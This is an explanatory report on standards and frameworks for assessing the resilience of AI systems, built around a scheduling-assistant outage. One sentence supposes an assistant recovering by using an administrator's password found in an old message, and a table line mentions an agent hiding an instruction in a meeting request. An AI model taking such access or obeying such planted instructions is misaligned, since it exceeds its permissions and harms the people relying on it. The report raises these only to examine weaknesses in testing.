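# Resilience Assessment Standards for AI Systems: What They Measure and How They Relate to Safety and Reliability Evaluation

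## What resilience means for an AI system

The resilience of an AI system is its ability to keep providing what people need from it when something disturbs it, and to recover any function it loses. The system includes the model, the software around it, the data and tools it draws on, the machines everything runs on and the people who operate it, and a disturbance can start in any of these. Resilience assessment tries to measure how far performance falls, how long it stays down and how much of it comes back.

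Suppose an office uses an assistant to schedule meetings. A language model reads each request, calls a calendar tool to find a time when everyone is free, and books it. It normally gets 19 requests in 20 right. At 10:00 the calendar tool stops responding. The model guesses at free times from old messages and confirms meetings that clash, and for ten minutes about half the bookings are wrong. Then a check in the surrounding software detects the failed calls, and the assistant stops confirming meetings and instead answers each request with a few provisional times. At 10:30 the tool comes back and normal booking resumes, but two clashing meetings stay in people's calendars until someone reports them.

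*When Tools Fail* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by calling tools), records a real case much like this one. A tool for converting dates and times returns an error on the first call. One model calls it again and finishes the task, while another abandons the tool after that single failure and leaves the later steps incomplete. Both models might do equally well when the tool works.

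### The definition in ISO/IEC 9837

In June 2026, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a vocabulary for resilience, *Systems and software engineering — Systems resilience concepts* (ISO/IEC 9837). It defines resilience as the "ability to provide required capability in the face of adversity". The standard applies to human-made systems in general, including products and services, so it covers AI systems without special provision.

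Capability, in the same vocabulary, is the "ability to do something useful under a particular set of conditions". The required capability is the part of this that the system must deliver. Adversity, or disturbance in plainer terms, is "anything that can degrade the required capability of the system, directly or indirectly". This very broad definition covers events that have happened and events that could. ISO/IEC uses a separate term, stress, for the force or demand that acts on the system directly. If the company behind the calendar tool ships a faulty update, the update is the disturbance and the unanswered calls are the stress.

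ISO/IEC then names three fundamental objectives. Avoiding means eliminating or reducing exposure to the disturbance. For example, the office could learn that the calendar company does maintenance on Tuesday mornings and hold its bookings until the afternoon. Withstanding means resisting the loss of capability once the stress arrives. The assistant could do this if it had a second connection to the calendars and switched over before anyone got a wrong booking. Recovering means replenishing lost capability, and the recovery can fall short of the loss, match it or exceed it. The assistant's recovery fell short because two clashing meetings were still in the calendars at half past ten.

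The line between withstanding and recovering depends on how often one measures performance. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) defines recovery time as the interval between a tool failure and the agent's return to correct execution. In one of its scenarios, an email tool fails, and a language model has to recognise the failure, consider alternatives, choose text messaging and write the new call. The paper puts this at 1 to 2.5 seconds. A pre-written fallback takes about 10 milliseconds but handles only single failures that the programmer foresaw. Anyone who samples performance once a minute would see no loss in either case and record both as withstanding.

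Resilience traditionally meant rebounding from a disruption, according to the September 2024 draft of ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering — Systems resilience concepts*. The meaning then grew to include withstanding stress and, "most recently", avoiding adversity. The draft also explains why recovery matters even in a well-protected system. Nobody can list every disturbance beforehand or predict how a complex system will respond to each, so engineers need to know how to restore a capability regardless of what caused its loss.

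Under the three objectives, the published standard defines 14 intermediate aims and 44 techniques. The aims include robustness and graceful degradation, which is the ability to move to an acceptable state after damage. Graceful degradation fairly describes what the assistant did when it began offering provisional times. The techniques include redundancy, such as the second calendar connection, and "human-in-the-loop", which means including people in the system so that it can adapt.

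### What the system must still deliver

A note to ISO/IEC's definition of resilience allows the requirements on a system during a disturbance to differ from those in normal operation. Otherwise, any drop below the normal requirements would be a failure, and a system that fell back to a reduced but useful service would count the same as one that collapsed. In the draft's wording, resilient systems "can operate in limited or degraded modes" under abnormal or extreme stress and then return to normal operations.

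This freedom matters to test designers because the same log of events can produce a pass or a fail, depending on the requirement. In the scheduling case, if the office requires 19 correct bookings in 20 at all times, the assistant fails for the full thirty minutes. If during an outage it only has to answer every request and never confirm a meeting that clashes, it fails for ten minutes and passes for the next twenty. If the office also allows fifteen minutes to reach that reduced service, the assistant passes outright.

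The tester has to write down the requirement before causing the disturbance, or the system's owner can lower it afterwards until the result looks good. The 2024 draft lists "acceptable time to recovery and minimum acceptable capability" among the things to define during project planning, and calls for buyers and suppliers to agree on acceptance criteria for performance under adversity. A requirement set in advance can still be too easy to meet, so readers need to know what it was to judge a pass.

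An assessment also needs to specify the disturbance and the period of observation. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) proposes a stress test for people who work with AI advice, and makes every finding conditional on "a protected function, a challenge protocol, and an observation window". A person can be resilient in one task and vulnerable in another. It seems right to limit findings about AI systems in the same way. An assistant that copes with a calendar that doesn't respond may do badly with one that promptly returns wrong information, because no failed call would trigger the check.

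### Robustness, reliability, safety and capability

Four neighbouring words often stand in for resilience, and each picks out something different in the office's morning.

- **Robustness** is the ability to keep functioning correctly under invalid inputs or stressful conditions. The assistant lacked it at ten o'clock, when the loss of one tool was enough to spoil half the bookings.
- **Reliability** is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. Here it might be the chance that the assistant gets through a working month without a failed booking while the calendar tool works as agreed.
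- **Safety** is the absence of unacceptable harm to people, property or the environment. It concerns what the clashing bookings did to anyone, which matters little for a staff lunch and a good deal for a hospital appointment.
- **Capability**, as AI researchers commonly use the word, is what the system can do when conditions are good: the 19 requests in 20.

Robustness and resilience are the hardest pair to distinguish. ISO/IEC treats robustness as one means to resilience. *Fundamental Concepts of Cyber Resilience* (2018) treats them as separate properties, where robustness determines how much damage an unexpected disturbance does and resilience determines how quickly the system recovers. By these definitions, the fall from 19 in 20 to one in two reflects the assistant's robustness, and the half hour reflects its resilience. *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (2026) makes robustness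 a component of resilience, as ISO/IEC does, but contrasts it with adaptability. A robust system tolerates trouble without changing its decisions, behaviour or configuration, while an adaptable one changes them. The switch to provisional times would count as adaptability.

*Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) describes reliability as binary, since a system either avoids failure or does not, and resilience as a range that runs from degraded operation through partial recovery to a condition better than the original. The paper argues that resilience is the better measure of a system's health where disruption is unavoidable, as in tightly connected infrastructure. That argument holds for a power grid struck by a storm, but less well for an AI assistant that breaks every hour and repairs itself within a minute, because its users would still want a different assistant despite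 its excellent recoveries.

Safety can conflict with resilience. An assistant that shuts down at the first error and never restarts has reached what engineers call a safe state, a condition without critical consequences, but it has not recovered. Another assistant might restore its service within seconds by using an administrator's password it found in an old message, and a score based only on recovery would rate it higher than the first.

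### Where the definitions disagree

ISO/IEC's definition is one of many. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists about ten definitions of resilience from different official documents. Under one, a system need only maintain required capability. Others require it to operate in a degraded state and then recover "in a time frame consistent with mission needs". Another describes an organisation's adaptive capability and does not mention technical systems.

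The oldest and most common idea of resilience is recovery. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023), a review of terms for critical infrastructure, reports that the vast majority of definitions treat restoring performance as central. *Fundamental Concepts of Cyber Resilience* puts the most emphasis on recovery, with an assessment that assumes the system has already been damaged and evaluates how quickly it recovers. But it also includes how well a system absorbs an attack among the questions that can be answered by analyzing resilience but not risk.

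A resilience measure based only on recovery can give odd results. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and metrics, includes one called multi-step task resilience, which divides the number of tasks in which an agent recovers by itself from initial errors by the total number of multi-step tasks. Taken literally, this formula gives a score of zero to an agent that never makes an initial error.

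Other definitions also cover the time before anything goes wrong. The European Union's wording for critical entities, which the German research organisation Fraunhofer reproduces in a collection of definitions, lists eight verbs, from "prevent" to "recover". Sen and Dasgupta (2026) leave prevention out of resilience in *Trustworthy Edge AI*, which discusses AI that runs on devices close to where the data arise. They assign preventing a compromise to security, and resilience takes over when prevention is incomplete.

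The remaining dispute is whether a resilient system must adapt. *Defining AI Agents* adopts a definition that combines withstanding, adapting and recovering, and explains adapting as learning from one disruption how to prepare for the next. ISO/IEC mentions adapting in a note, as one of several abilities, so a system that never learns can still qualify. Four variants of the scheduling assistant show how much these choices affect which systems count as resilient.

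| Definition | Holds bookings until maintenance is over | Spare connection hides the outage | Fails, then recovers | Fails, recovers, handles the next outage better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | Resilient | Resilient | Resilient | Resilient |
| Sen and Dasgupta | Outside the definition | Resilient | Resilient | Resilient |
| *Fundamental Concepts of Cyber Resilience* | Outside the definition | Nothing to assess | Resilient | Resilient |
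| *Defining AI Agents* | Outside the definition | Incomplete | Incomplete | Resilient |

ISO/IEC's broad definition suits designers, who should be free to choose the cheapest protection, but it is less convenient for testers. A tester who deliberately cuts the calendar connection bypasses any means the assistant has of avoiding the outage, so the test measures only how well it withstands the outage and recovers. Evidence about avoidance must come from another source, such as a record of how often outages reach the assistant in ordinary use.

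### Three senses of "AI resilience"

In public discussion, the phrase "AI resilience" has spread well beyond AI systems. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that UK searches for it rose 4,500% in a year. The more than 50 experts who contributed to the article could not entirely agree on its meaning. A backup team took it to mean restoring a system after an agent had deleted something, while a security team took it to mean treating the agent as a new kind of identity.

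Some of this disagreement is about whose resilience is at stake. Many writers mean the resilience of an organisation that uses AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing* that operators of US critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI Is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* describes the purpose of AI resilience as preserving critical operations and trust in AI-driven decisions. Organisational resilience already has its own standards, including the British code of practice BS 65000, which wired-gov's *Organisational resilience* (2026) introduces.

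Others use "resilience" to describe a whole society exposed to AI. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba describes the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme and compares it to the hydrants, fire departments and building codes that cities developed against fire. The programme's first four areas are biological threats, cyber threats, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Woollaston cites a $25 billion commitment to this work, but according to Zaremba's footnote, the sum also covers life sciences and curing disease. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the Age of AI* (2026) is also about the resilience of people and institutions.

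An AI system can have poor resilience while the organisation using it has good resilience. If a clinic's scheduling assistant fails for half an hour, the clinic may still miss no appointments because the receptionist keeps a paper diary. If every clinic in a city relied on the same calendar company, an outage there would be a matter of societal resilience, and the quality of any one assistant would make little difference.

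In the standards sense, resilience assessment concerns the AI system. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Resilience Assessment of AI Systems* (2025) proposes a technical specification with that stated scope. People can be part of the system, so its boundary needs to be drawn with care. The receptionist's paper diary belongs to the system under assessment, and its effect counts in the result, if the office has made the receptionist responsible for checking the assistant's bookings, but not if the receptionist just happens to keep one.

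## Which standards cover resilience and how far they have got

ISO and IEC have not yet published a method for assessing the resilience of an AI system. They are preparing one, TS 25864, and several of their finished documents cover parts of resilience assessment under other names. An office that wanted to assess its scheduling assistant today would have to assemble a method from those documents.

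### The planned specification, TS 25864

A ballot on whether to start work on ISO/IEC's *Resilience Assessment of AI Systems* (2025) opened on 19 November 2025. The proposal's two-sentence scope describes a framework of "guidelines, methodologies, and quantifiable metrics". The ballot evidently passed, because the German standards register gives 17 February 2026 as the start date of ISO/IEC's *Resilience assessment of AI systems* (2026). The register lists WG 3, the trustworthiness working group of SC 42, as the group responsible. SC 42 is the AI subcommittee of ISO/IEC JTC 1, the two organisations' joint committee on information technology.

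By June 2026 the project had reached stage 20.00 on ISO's list of SC 42 documents, meaning the committee had done little more than register it. It is the only one of the list's about 90 entries with the word "resilience" in its title.

No text of the specification is public, so its metrics are unknown. The promised "quantifiable metrics" suggest that it will contain more than advice, but it could define how to measure recovery time and leave users to set the acceptable limit. The scope doesn't define resilience. ISO/IEC's *Systems resilience concepts* (2026), the vocabulary with the three objectives of avoiding, withstanding and recovering, came out four months after the project began. WG 3 could adopt its definition or write a new one.

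### How a specification gets made

ISO/IEC numbers the stages of a project in tens. A technical specification normally passes through these:

1. At the proposal stage (10), someone fills in a form and the committee's national members vote on it. The form for a sister project, ISO/IEC's *Reliability assessment of AI systems*, warns that proposals without adequate justification "risk rejection or referral to the originator".
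2. At the preparatory stage (20), a working group writes a draft. TS 25864 was here in June 2026.
3. At the committee stage (30), the national members comment on the draft.
4. At the approval stage (50), they vote on a final draft.
5. At stage 60, ISO and IEC publish it.

An International Standard goes through an extra stage, stage 40, in which national standards bodies vote on a draft before the final draft. A specification can skip this stage, so it needs less agreement.

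A registered project can still take years to publish. ISO/IEC registered the project for its *Overview of testing AI systems* in February 2022. The committee ballot on the draft (2024) opened in December 2024, and the finished document (2025) came out in November 2025, three years and eight months after registration. At that pace TS 25864 would appear in autumn 2029, though one example is a weak basis for a forecast.

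The last steps before publication can go quickly, but a draft can also return to the committee after a vote. Members voted on the final draft of ISO/IEC's *Guidance for quality evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems* (2023) from 28 September to 23 November 2023, and publication followed two months later. Voting on ISO/IEC's *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (2025) closed in September 2025, and the draft was back with the committee by the end of October. A second version had reached the approval stage by June 2026.

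ISO/IEC standards are voluntary. A company has to meet their requirements only if it claims to do so, or if a contract or law requires it to. Draft standards carry a notice on the cover that national regulations may come to refer to them. In these documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. The 2025 overview of testing uses both. For example, it requires testers to follow ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-2, a general standard for software test processes, and a tester who doesn't cannot claim to conform to the overview. The 2024 guidance on quality evaluation mostly uses "should".

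Nobody can yet tell whether TS 25864 will mostly use "shall" or "should". If it mostly uses "should", two companies could both say they had followed the specification after doing quite different tests.

### Where resilience sits in the quality model

A quality model is a structured list of the properties that make a product good. ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (ISO/IEC 25059, 2023) adapts the general software list in ISO/IEC 25010 to AI. Teams can use it to specify what they want from an AI system and check whether they have left anything out.

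Resilience is not on the list as a property of its own. Its nearest relatives are four parts of reliability:

- Availability is whether the service is running and reachable when someone needs it.
- Fault tolerance is whether it works as intended despite faults in its hardware or software.
- Recoverability is whether, after an interruption or failure, it can restore the affected data and return to the state it should be in.
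- Robustness is how well it keeps giving correct results "under any circumstances". ISO/IEC added this one for AI systems, while the other three come from the general model.

The scheduling assistant would score differently on these four over the same half hour. Its availability was perfect, because it answered every request, including the ones it got wrong. Its fault tolerance was poor, because one failed tool spoiled half the bookings. It recovered normal service at 10:30 but not all its data, because two clashing meetings were still in the calendars. Its robustness was poor during the ten minutes of wrong bookings. An office whose contract specified only availability would have no grounds for complaint.

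The model has no rule for combining the four. It works as a checklist without one, but a resilience assessment has to connect them, because the number of people who got a wrong booking depends on both how far performance fell and how long it stayed down.

The first edition also treats resilience as an aspect of robustness, which it describes as covering, among other things, "environmental conditions encompassing generalization, resilience, reliability". This is circular, because reliability is listed under robustness and robustness is already a part of reliability. ISO/IEC 9837 reverses the order and makes robustness one of the aims under resilience. *Functional safety and AI systems*, an ISO/IEC technical report, uses the word more narrowly in a heading on "resilience to adversarial and intentional malicious inputs", which other documents would call robustness.

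WG 3 will presumably have to resolve this, since it produced the older documents. *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3*, a list from the Latvian standards body LVS, attributes the quality model and the functional safety report to the group.

Some definitions of resilience require the ability to adapt. ISO/IEC calls this functional adaptability and puts it in a different part of the quality model, under functional suitability, next to correctness. A system can qualify without learning if it switches between models in response to events, so an assistant that moved to a simpler scheduling model during the outage would probably qualify. But more adaptability isn't always better. A system that learns from its own uncertain decisions can reinforce its mistakes, and a test that rewards any change of behaviour after a disturbance would miss this.

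### What the second edition changes

National bodies voted on the draft second edition of ISO/IEC's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025) from 18 December 2025 to 12 March 2026. A European catalogue lists July 2027 as the publication date of the European version.

The draft follows the 2023 revision of the general software model. Under reliability, it replaces "maturity" with "faultlessness" and keeps the four parts that matter for resilience. It makes safety its own characteristic, with "fail safe" as one of its parts, and adds "resistance" to security. It also adds environmental sustainability and a separate model for the quality of AI services.

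None of this adds a characteristic called resilience, and the relevant properties are now more spread out. The assistant's fallback to provisional times could plausibly count towards fault tolerance under reliability or fail safe under safety. A team using the model to assess resilience should decide which before it starts, or it may count the same behaviour twice.

### Measurement in ISO/IEC 25058

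ISO/IEC's *Guidance for quality evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems* (2024), numbered TS 25058, is a companion to the quality model. It covers how to evaluate the properties listed in the model's first edition, in order. It deliberately contains no exact measurements or thresholds because these vary with the nature of each system.

It has one sentence each on availability, fault tolerance and recoverability, and all three refer the reader to ISO/IEC 25023, a 2016 standard of quality measures for software and systems in general. This may be enough when a server crashes and restarts, because everyone can see when the service stopped and when it came back. But the assistant kept running while it made wrong bookings for ten minutes, so somebody has to decide whether that counts as a failure and when the failure began.

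Robustness gets far more space. ISO/IEC recommends first defining the normal conditions the system is meant for and testing across their full range. Testers then try rare and abnormal events, find the points at which the system breaks, and decide whether it is robust enough for likely future needs. ISO/IEC also suggests defenses against attacks, such as checking inputs and outputs for anomalies.

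The part closest to resilience concerns backup workflows. A system can attach a confidence score to each output and, when the score is too low, hand over to a backup such as a queue for human staff, a simple set of rules, a statistical model or a separate AI system. The scheduling assistant, for example, would pass doubtful requests to the receptionist. The backup should also be ready to take over when the main system produces no output. This method depends on accurate scores. If the assistant guessed free times from old messages and gave those guesses high scores, it would never trigger the backup. ISO/IEC therefore also recommends calibrating the scores against test data.

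The advice covers how to build a backup workflow but does not call for measuring how long it takes to start. The same document does recommend this kind of timing in its guidance on user controllability, the degree to which a user can step in. That guidance advises testers to measure how long it takes to hand over control and to check that the controls still work during faults, which testers can inject deliberately. Timing and fault injection would also suit a resilience test, but the document applies them here to the controls and not to the service itself.

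WG 3 began work on a revision, ISO/IEC's *Measurement and guidance for quality evaluation of AI systems* (2025), on 25 July 2025. The new edition will be a full International Standard and, according to its abstract, is due to contain "a set of quality measures". In June 2026 it was at stage 20.00, the same stage as TS 25864.

The same working group is therefore drafting quality measures, which should include recoverability, and resilience metrics at the same time. It would help if both measured recovery time from the same starting point. If one started from the beginning of the outage and the other from when somebody noticed it, the assistant could have two official recovery times for the same outage.

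### The ISO/IEC 42119 testing series

The 42119 series covers testing AI systems in general. Part 2, ISO/IEC's 2025 overview, bases testing on risk. A team lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how serious each problem is, ranks the problems, and chooses tests for the ones that testing can address. The team would rate an outage of the calendar tool as fairly likely and moderately serious, and might cut the connection on purpose to see what happens.

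Part 2 lists "disaster/recovery testing" among the common types of test for any software, along with accessibility and installability. The specialist tests for AI cover the quality of the data and the behaviour of the model. This division seems sensible, but both kinds of test could miss the scheduling failure. A standard recovery test might confirm that the calendar connection comes back, and a model test might confirm that the model schedules well with a working calendar. Neither would necessarily show that the model confirms bad bookings while the connection is down. Integration testing, which checks whether components work together, could catch this if the testers included a failed component.

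Starting from a list of risks is a weakness in resilience testing because the team tests for the outages on the list, while part of resilience is coping with outages that aren't on it. ISO/IEC also allows teams to treat a risk without testing, such as by accepting it or writing a contingency plan. A recovery plan is useful, but there is no evidence that it works until somebody tries it.

Part 3, which failed its first final ballot, covers methods that complement testing. These include mathematical proofs about a system's behaviour, and simulation, which lets engineers try conditions that would be impractical to create physically. ISO/IEC also describes a problem with testing self-driving cars. Developers have tested them among human drivers, but as more of the surrounding cars drive themselves, it becomes harder to know beforehand what the right result of a test would be. An assessor checking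 whether performance has returned to normal will have the same difficulty if normal performance has changed.

Part 7 will cover red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and Part 8 will cover systems that generate text from prompts. Both were at stage 20.00 in June 2026.

SC 42 is working on two more assessment methods, for properties related to resilience. ISO/IEC's *Reliability assessment of AI systems* will define reliability metrics and a statistical procedure, and ISO/IEC's *Methodology for the use of statistical methods* covers the robustness of neural networks. Both are further along in development than TS 25864.

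### "Secure and resilient" in the NIST framework

In the United States, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, lists "secure and resilient" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. It defines a system as resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events or changes in its environment or use, or if it can keep its functions through change and degrade safely and gracefully when necessary. Reduced service can therefore be a good result, as it can under ISO/IEC 9837.

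The framework describes resilience as the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event. The event need not be an attack, so the calendar outage counts. The framework's concept of security includes resilience and adds measures to avoid, protect against, respond to or recover from attacks.

The framework asks organisations to evaluate and document security and resilience together, which can hide a weakness in one of them. Bureau of AI's glossary entry *Secure and Resilient* points out that a system can be strong in one and weak in the other, and that good prevention does not guarantee resilience. A company could submit a thorough report on attempted break-ins under the joint heading without knowing how its system behaves when a supplier goes offline.

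NIST's AI Risk Management Framework gives no metric or pass mark for resilience. Its 2024 profile for generative AI adds suggested actions but also leaves users to set the pass mark.

### The documents side by side

The statuses of unfinished ISO/IEC projects are those of June 2026.

| Document | Status | Object assessed | Is recovery measured? | Metric or threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 25864 | Registered project | Resilience of AI systems | Unknown | Metrics promised, thresholds not mentioned |
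| ISO/IEC 9837 | Published 2026 | Systems in general (vocabulary only) | Defined, not measured | Neither |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Published 2023, second edition in draft | Quality of AI systems | Named as recoverability, not measured | Neither |
| ISO/IEC TS 25058 | Published 2024, revision begun | Quality of AI systems | By reference to ISO/IEC 25023 | Measures by reference, no thresholds |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Published 2025 | AI systems and their components | Recovery testing listed as an option | None for recovery |
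| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | Second final draft | AI systems, including their non-AI components | Not in the stated scope | None for recovery |
| ISO/IEC TS 25570 | Working draft | Reliability of AI systems | Not in the stated scope | Reliability metrics planned |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Draft, voting closed | Robustness of neural networks | Not in the stated scope | Statistical methods for robustness |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Published 2023 | AI systems and the risks they pose | Evaluation requested, method left open | Neither |

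## Choosing the disturbances and planning the test

A resilience test has to disturb the system on purpose, because otherwise it shows only normal performance. Standard and Beling (2023) draw this conclusion for US military systems in *Measuring Operational Resilience Pilot*. Testers have to choose the disturbances themselves, since ISO/IEC's overview of AI testing leaves each team to list what could go wrong with its own system. That choice can determine the result, as the scheduling assistant might cope well when a tester cuts its calendar connection but badly when the requests it receives slowly change.

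### Where disturbances enter

One way to find candidate disturbances is to go through each part of the system and its surroundings and consider what could go wrong there. The table lists seven points where a disturbance can enter, with an example for each. A disturbance counts as silent if nobody would notice it quickly without looking for it.

| Point of entry | Example | Onset | Cause | Visible or silent |
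|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and sensors | Fog thickens in front of a delivery robot's camera | Gradual | Accidental | Visible |
| Training data | Spammers mark junk mail as wanted, and a filter retrains on the false labels | Gradual | Hostile | Silent |
| The model and its updates | A supplier replaces the language model behind an application | Sudden | Accidental | Often silent |
| Tools and interfaces | The calendar tool stops responding | Sudden | Accidental | Visible |
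| Computing infrastructure | A memory fault flips one bit in the stored model | Sudden | Accidental | Silent |
| Other agents | Another company's agent hides an instruction in a meeting request | Sudden | Hostile | Silent |
| Operators | Receptionists stop checking bookings because the assistant is usually right | Gradual | Accidental | Silent |

The labels apply only to the examples, and other disturbances at the same point can behave differently. A power cut in a data centre, for instance, is easy to notice. MLSysBook's *Robust AI*, a textbook chapter, also separates transient hardware faults from permanent ones. Restarting the machine may fix a transient fault but not a permanent one, so a test of recovery should include both.

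*FAIR* (Zeng, Lourentzou and colleagues, 2025) uses a coarser division for AI in factories: data quality, the AI pipeline, and the cyber-physical layer of machines and their controls. An office would do better to separate its supplier's model from its own tools, because different people have to repair them.

Real failures start in many parts of a system. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) collected 150 incident reports from AI systems with several components, such as document search, a language model and tools. Document search accounted for 25% of the incidents, text generation for 21%, tools for 19%, the software that coordinates the components for 19%, and mismatched data between components for 16%. A tester who disturbed only the language model would miss the sources of about four-fifths of these incidents.

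In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong output that passed every automatic health check. People took an average of 4.2 days to detect these silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. At one company, a scheduled job replaced the model that converts documents into numbers for search, but left the old model in place for users' questions. The search still returned results, but they were irrelevant, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days until a user complained.

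These shares are a poor guide to how often each kind of trouble happens. Paul and Nandy included only incidents with a documented cause that visibly affected users or set off an alert, so silent failures that nobody traced are missing. They also left out cloud outages unless the system's own design made them worse.

Engineers use the term grey failure for a component that is neither fully working nor fully failed. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which is about AI in financial services, argues that AI makes grey failure the normal case. A service can be "continuously available and continuously wrong", much as the scheduling assistant was for ten minutes. Testing for silent failures therefore requires a set of requests with known right answers.

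### Origin, predictability and severity

ISO/IEC's 2024 draft on resilience concepts credits the sociologist Ron Westrum with three dimensions for describing a disturbance.

Origin is where the disturbance comes from. The draft lists the environment, people (hostile, friendly or neutral) and failures of the system itself. A colleague who tidies up the shared calendar can do as much damage as an attacker, but an attacker might try again in a different way once the office restricts who can edit the calendar, while the colleague will not.

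Predictability is how well anyone could have foreseen the disturbance. The office can look up the calendar company's Tuesday maintenance. It can expect an unplanned outage sooner or later without knowing the date, and there will be some events that nobody thought of. Predictability affects how the tester runs the test, because warning the receptionist is realistic for planned maintenance but would spoil a test of an unplanned outage.

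Severity is how much the disturbance disrupts the system. Testers can run the test at several levels of severity, since a pass at one level gives little idea of what happens at the next. *System Resilience*, an article by Brtis, Cureton and colleagues in an online guide to systems engineering, includes "resilience levels" among its candidate metrics. These rate a system by whether it still provides the required capability as the disturbances get more severe.

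Some disturbances don't fit on such a scale. *Defining AI Agents* separates events that deplete a resource, which it describes by their probability and severity, from events for which the agent has no established policy. For example, the calendar company might halve the number of calls it allows per hour, and a tester could vary that limit in steps. But if the office introduced a kind of meeting the assistant had never scheduled, the assistant would need a new plan, and a tester would have no obvious unit for measuring how new the situation is.

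Once the dimensions are settled, a tester can vary them as in any planned experiment. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a 2024 simulation study by Pan and colleagues, who injected errors into software that detects objects and estimates position. They chose the simulated weather and the timing of the errors in advance. Because they injected the errors themselves, they knew when each one began, which records from real use often don't show.

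### Why slow drift needs a different test from an outage

Westrum's dimensions leave out time. An outage has a clear start, so the tester can cut the connection, watch for an hour and restore it. With drift, each day looks much like the one before. For example, staff might gradually start asking for more meetings across time zones, which the assistant handles less well.

Suppose the assistant's accuracy falls by a tenth of a percentage point each day, in an office that sends it 480 requests a day. Chance moves the daily figure by about one point in either direction, so a monitor that compares each day with the last would register only noise. After 50 days, accuracy has fallen from 95% to 90%, and a monitor that compares it with the original level would show a drop five times the usual daily variation.

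A drift test needs a fixed reference and a long observation period. The most useful result is how far performance fell before anyone noticed. Testers can save time by replaying 50 days of change in one day, but this makes the drift easier to notice, both for people and for any monitor that compares one day with the next.

Recovery also differs between an outage and drift. The calendar company will eventually repair its tool, and the assistant may return to normal without doing anything, so the tester must record both when the outage ended and when the assistant's service came back. Drift usually doesn't reverse. Staff will keep meeting across time zones, and the assistant recovers only if it adapts to the new requests or someone maintaining it makes the change. ISO/IEC's draft lists "drift correction" as a separate technique, which keeps a system within acceptable limits before it fails.

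### FOREST, a framework for testing under cyberattack

The Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a US research network that works for the Department of Defense, has produced two frameworks for planning resilience tests. The earlier one is FOREST. *Framework for Operational Resilience in Engineering and System Test (FOREST) Part I* (McDermott, Clifford and colleagues, 2022) sets out its method for cyberattacks, and a second article applied it to Silverfish, a fictional defence system. The researchers later tried the approach on a real weapons programme.

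FOREST divides a system's response to an attack into steps, called Testable Resilience Efficacy Elements (TREEs), so that engineers can write and test a requirement for each. As Peter Beling of Virginia Tech explains in SERC's *Test and Evaluation for Cyberattack Resilience* (2023), the system has to sense the attack, work out which parts the attack has reached and establish what its operators can still trust. Other elements cover the operators' roles, the decision about how to respond, and testing again afterwards. Because each step has its own requirement, a failed test shows which step went wrong.

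The measurements that Standard and Beling describe depend on a sentinel, a well-protected component that watches the rest of the system and can switch it to a backup mode. The tester injects a scenario that would lead to a loss, then counts the hazardous actions and times how long the system stays in a hazardous state. The tester compares runs with and without the backup mode to measure its benefit.

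In the scheduling story, confirming a meeting without seeing the calendars would be a hazardous action. The hazardous state lasts well past 10:30, for as long as a clashing meeting remains in someone's calendar.

### FAIREST, the version for AI

SERC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Resilience Through Evaluation of Systems and Technology*, or FAIREST, extends FOREST to systems that contain AI. Virginia Tech produced the report, dated 17 December 2025, with Emma Meno as principal investigator. The researchers wanted a new framework because AI brings problems that older tests weren't designed for, including data drift, poisoned training data and decisions that engineers cannot easily explain.

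FAIREST calls disturbances "catalysts". Its taxonomy separates adversarial catalysts from non-adversarial ones and gives each a set of attributes. SERC intends the taxonomy for designing experiments or assessing risks. For fog, a tester might use density, speed of onset and duration as attributes, and then test different combinations of their values in a series of runs.

The method has nine elements, which SERC now calls "testable requirements elicitation elements". SERC's March 2026 summary, *Framework for AI Resilience through Evaluation of Systems and Technology (FAIREST)*, lists eight without defining them. The right-hand column below gives one plausible reading of each for the calendar outage.

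| Element | Possible requirement for the scheduling assistant |
|---|---|
| Degradation detection | Notice failed calendar calls within one minute |
| Root cause attribution | Distinguish a calendar outage from a fault in the model |
| Response | Stop confirming meetings and offer provisional times |
| Evaluation | Check that the provisional times are useful to staff |
| Operator confidence | Show the receptionist why the service has changed |
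| Operator readiness | Make sure the receptionist can find and correct clashing bookings |
| Execution assurance | Verify that the switch to provisional times took effect |
| Retesting | Repeat the outage after repairs and after later updates |

SERC spreads the nine elements across three testing phases. In resilience planning, the team decides before the disturbance what the system must do. Resilient response covers what the system does under the disturbance, and human-AI teaming covers the people who work with it. The elements are interconnected, so a team can return to an earlier one. If the receptionist couldn't find the clashing bookings, for example, the team might go back and require the assistant to keep a list of every booking it made without the calendar.

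Two of the eight elements directly concern the operator. Including them is a strength of FAIREST, because a test of the software alone would credit the assistant with a fallback that the receptionist switches off. It also makes testing more expensive, since people's time costs more than extra program runs.

To demonstrate the method, the researchers simulated several agents crossing a minefield, with falling visibility as the catalyst. A strategy designed with FAIREST hit fewer mines than a model whose performance had degraded. SERC's summary doesn't give the number of mines, runs or agents, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

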